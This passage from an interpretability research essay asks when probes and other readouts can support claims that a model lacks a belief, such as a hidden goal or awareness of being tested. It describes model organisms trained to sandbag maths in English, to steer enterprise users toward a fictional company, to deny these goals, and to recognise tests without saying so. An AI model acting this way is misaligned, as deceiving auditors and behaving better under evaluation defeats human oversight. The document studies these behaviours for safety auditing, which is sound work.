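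One Qwen model with eight billion parameters revealed 26% of the facts about sensitive subjects. After the researchers fine-tuned it to be honest about unrelated matters, it revealed 73%. The fine-tuning data did not mention the sensitive subjects, so the model must already have encoded the additional facts. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat also made the answers more truthful, which suggests that part of the effect came from weakening the censorship rather than teaching honesty.

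Having the model continue the user's side of the conversation had revealed secrets in earlier studies, but here it produced less honest answers than asking directly. A sparse autoencoder mostly found features tied to particular words. An auditor who had tried only these two methods might have wrongly reported that the model knew little about the subject. The model may never have learned the remaining 27% of the facts, or the fine-tuning may not have been enough to bring them out.

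### Did the probe fail, or was the belief absent?

The maths case is harder because nobody can look up the right answer. Cooney and colleagues trained a Qwen model to answer maths questions wrongly in English and correctly in other languages, and to deny doing so. Hollinsworth and colleagues' axial probe distinguished its false denials from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of only 0.63 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.71). The AUROC rose to 0.93 when they put an English maths question and the model's answer earlier in the conversation. They suggest that the probe was working properly and that, without the example, the model may not have believed it had this goal.

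The way the researchers chose the lies makes this less convincing. They kept a denial only if the model's written reasoning had revealed the hidden goal, for example by saying that it was "trained to underperform on math questions in English". The model therefore had the goal available when it wrote the denial. The researchers then deleted the reasoning and ran the conversation through the model again to collect the activations, so the goal may have been active when the model lied but not when the probe was applied. However, the probe's AUROC was still only 0.70 in a separate comparison that kept the reasoning, so the deletion probably explains only a small part of the failure.

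The three other probe designs scored between 0.60 and 0.64. An activation oracle scored 0.80 on the same conversations, and the difference was too large to be sampling error. The activations therefore contained usable information that the axial probe missed, perhaps because the oracle read more layers and tokens.

The rise to 0.93 is also ambiguous, because the added example may have reminded the model of its goal or given the model and the probe new evidence of a lie. In that example, the model had just got a maths question wrong, so anyone who checked the answer could see that its denial was false. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a maths question that the model has not yet answered. They could also change the representation that the probe reads and see whether the model's maths improves. The probe certainly missed something, but it is still unclear whether the model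 held the belief throughout.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model that gives better evidence that a belief can be absent. Its instructions include a line identifying the user as an enterprise or a free customer. The model behaves like the original with free customers, but with enterprise customers it steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so.

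| | Enterprise | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends Bird Labs when asked about chips | 158 of 159 | 0 of 159 |
| Denies having the goal | 92 of 92 | 90 of 90 |
| AUROC of the probe on these denials | 0.997 | 0.745 |
| Denials flagged, at a threshold set for 2% false alarms | 94% | 2% |

The same probe works almost perfectly on the same weights when one word in the instructions changes, so the low score for free customers is unlikely to come from the probe's function class or layer. The model's behaviour also changes with the customer. Together, these results support the claim that the model does not believe it has the goal when it talks to free customers. But the AUROC of 0.745 for free customers is still well above chance, so some trace of the goal may remain, or the probe may be reacting to differences in topic.

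An auditor who tested this model only as a free customer would have correctly found no hidden goal in that context, but would have been wrong to conclude that the model had none. Cooney and colleagues note that arguments for a model's safety may rest on claims made with at least 95% confidence, such as "this model does not believe it has goal G". They conclude that current lie detectors cannot support such claims.

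### Claims that a model did not recognise a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better as a result. Developers usually check for this by counting how often the model mentions being tested, but a fall in that count is hard to interpret. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AI Security Institute results in which Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. The question itself may have made the models suspicious, so neither measure directly shows what a model recognised during the test.

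A high count is easier to interpret than a low one. If a model wrote in nearly every test that it might be under evaluation, no one could reasonably call it unaware.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), at least 93.9% of each of six models' responses showed no sign that the model suspected a test. Linear probes still distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model. So the models encoded some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but the probe results do not show that the models understood it as a sign of being tested.

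Donnelly and colleagues got labels for individual prompts by training a Qwen model to add the symbol "§" to its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention tests in its written reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations, using readout methods built on the original model. Just before the reasoning began, the best of ten linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.66 across four benchmarks. The best readout from the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words the model is disposed to output, reached 0.72, and the best activation-oracle readout reached 0.63. These figures slightly overstate performance because they are the best of many. On two of the benchmarks, the best probe was indistinguishable from chance.

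Without the symbol, an auditor might have taken the probe's results on those two benchmarks as evidence that the model had not noticed the tests. But the readers may have failed because they were applied before the model started to reason, when it may not yet have recognised the test, or because the later training changed how the model represents tests. The symbol is also an imperfect label. It tended to appear on prompts that the original model had described as exam questions, but slightly less often on those where it had suspected someone of testing its intentions. A reader meant to detect suspicion could therefore do badly simply because the symbol mostly marks exam questions.

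### What a negative claim should contain

A defensible claim that a model does not know something specifies the class of functions tested, the layers and tokens they were applied to, and the data they were trained on. It also includes an error bar and a positive control, which is a fact of known difficulty that the model does represent and the same procedure should find. Theory can sometimes replace part of the experiment, as the theorem behind LEACE does for linear classifiers when the mean activation is the same for every class of a property.

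In Villuri and colleagues' maze task, a small Qwen model read a list of moves and had to judge whether a stated final position was correct. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.58 for paths of four to six moves and 0.70 for paths of two or three. The shorter paths are a suitable control because they show that the procedure can detect this kind of judgement when the model partly manages the calculation. The researchers conclude that there was essentially nothing to find for the longer paths. But with 1,600 trials, 0.58 is probably slightly better than chance, so "very little" would be a safer description.

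Now suppose that an auditor wants to know whether a model represents that a conversation is a test. The auditor trains a linear probe on the last prompt token at layer 30, then scores it on 75 new tests and 75 ordinary conversations. The AUROC is 0.52. Hanley and McNeil gave a standard formula for the error in 1982. For an AUROC of A, with m positive and n negative cases,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn),

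where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Here Q₁ is 0.351, Q₂ is 0.356 and A² is 0.270, so the standard error is about 0.047. The 95% interval is 0.52 ± 1.96 × 0.047, or roughly 0.43 to 0.61.

The result is consistent with a probe that performs at chance, but also with one that detects a weak signal. If the probe's true AUROC were 0.60, a test of this size would give an interval that includes 0.5 about four times in ten. Narrowing the interval to ±0.02 would take about 1,600 conversations of each kind. The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent. If the 75 tests were variations on 15 scenarios, the true uncertainty could be much larger.

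The interval describes only this trained probe, and a better linear probe might exist at the same layer. The positive control checks whether the training procedure can find a similarly weak signal that is known to exist. Suppose the model gives different explanations to experts and beginners, and a linear probe trained on thousands of conversations can distinguish the two kinds of user with an AUROC of 0.70. The auditor trains a new probe for this property with only as many labels as the probe for tests had, and scores it on 75 conversations of each kind. If the new probe gets 0.55, the procedure cannot reliably find signals this weak, and the 0.52 is little evidence that the layer lacks one about tests. If it gets 0.70, with an interval of 0.62 to 0.78, the 0.52 is better evidence that the layer holds no similarly readable signal about tests. An easy control, such as the language of the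 conversation, would show that the code runs but not that the procedure can find weak signals.

If the control succeeded, the auditor could report that this procedure found no sign of test recognition at layer 30 in these conversations, even though it detected a property known to be moderately hard to find. To conclude that the model did not know it was being tested, the auditor would need similar results from other kinds of reader, at other layers and tokens, and in conversations more like those where recognition would matter.
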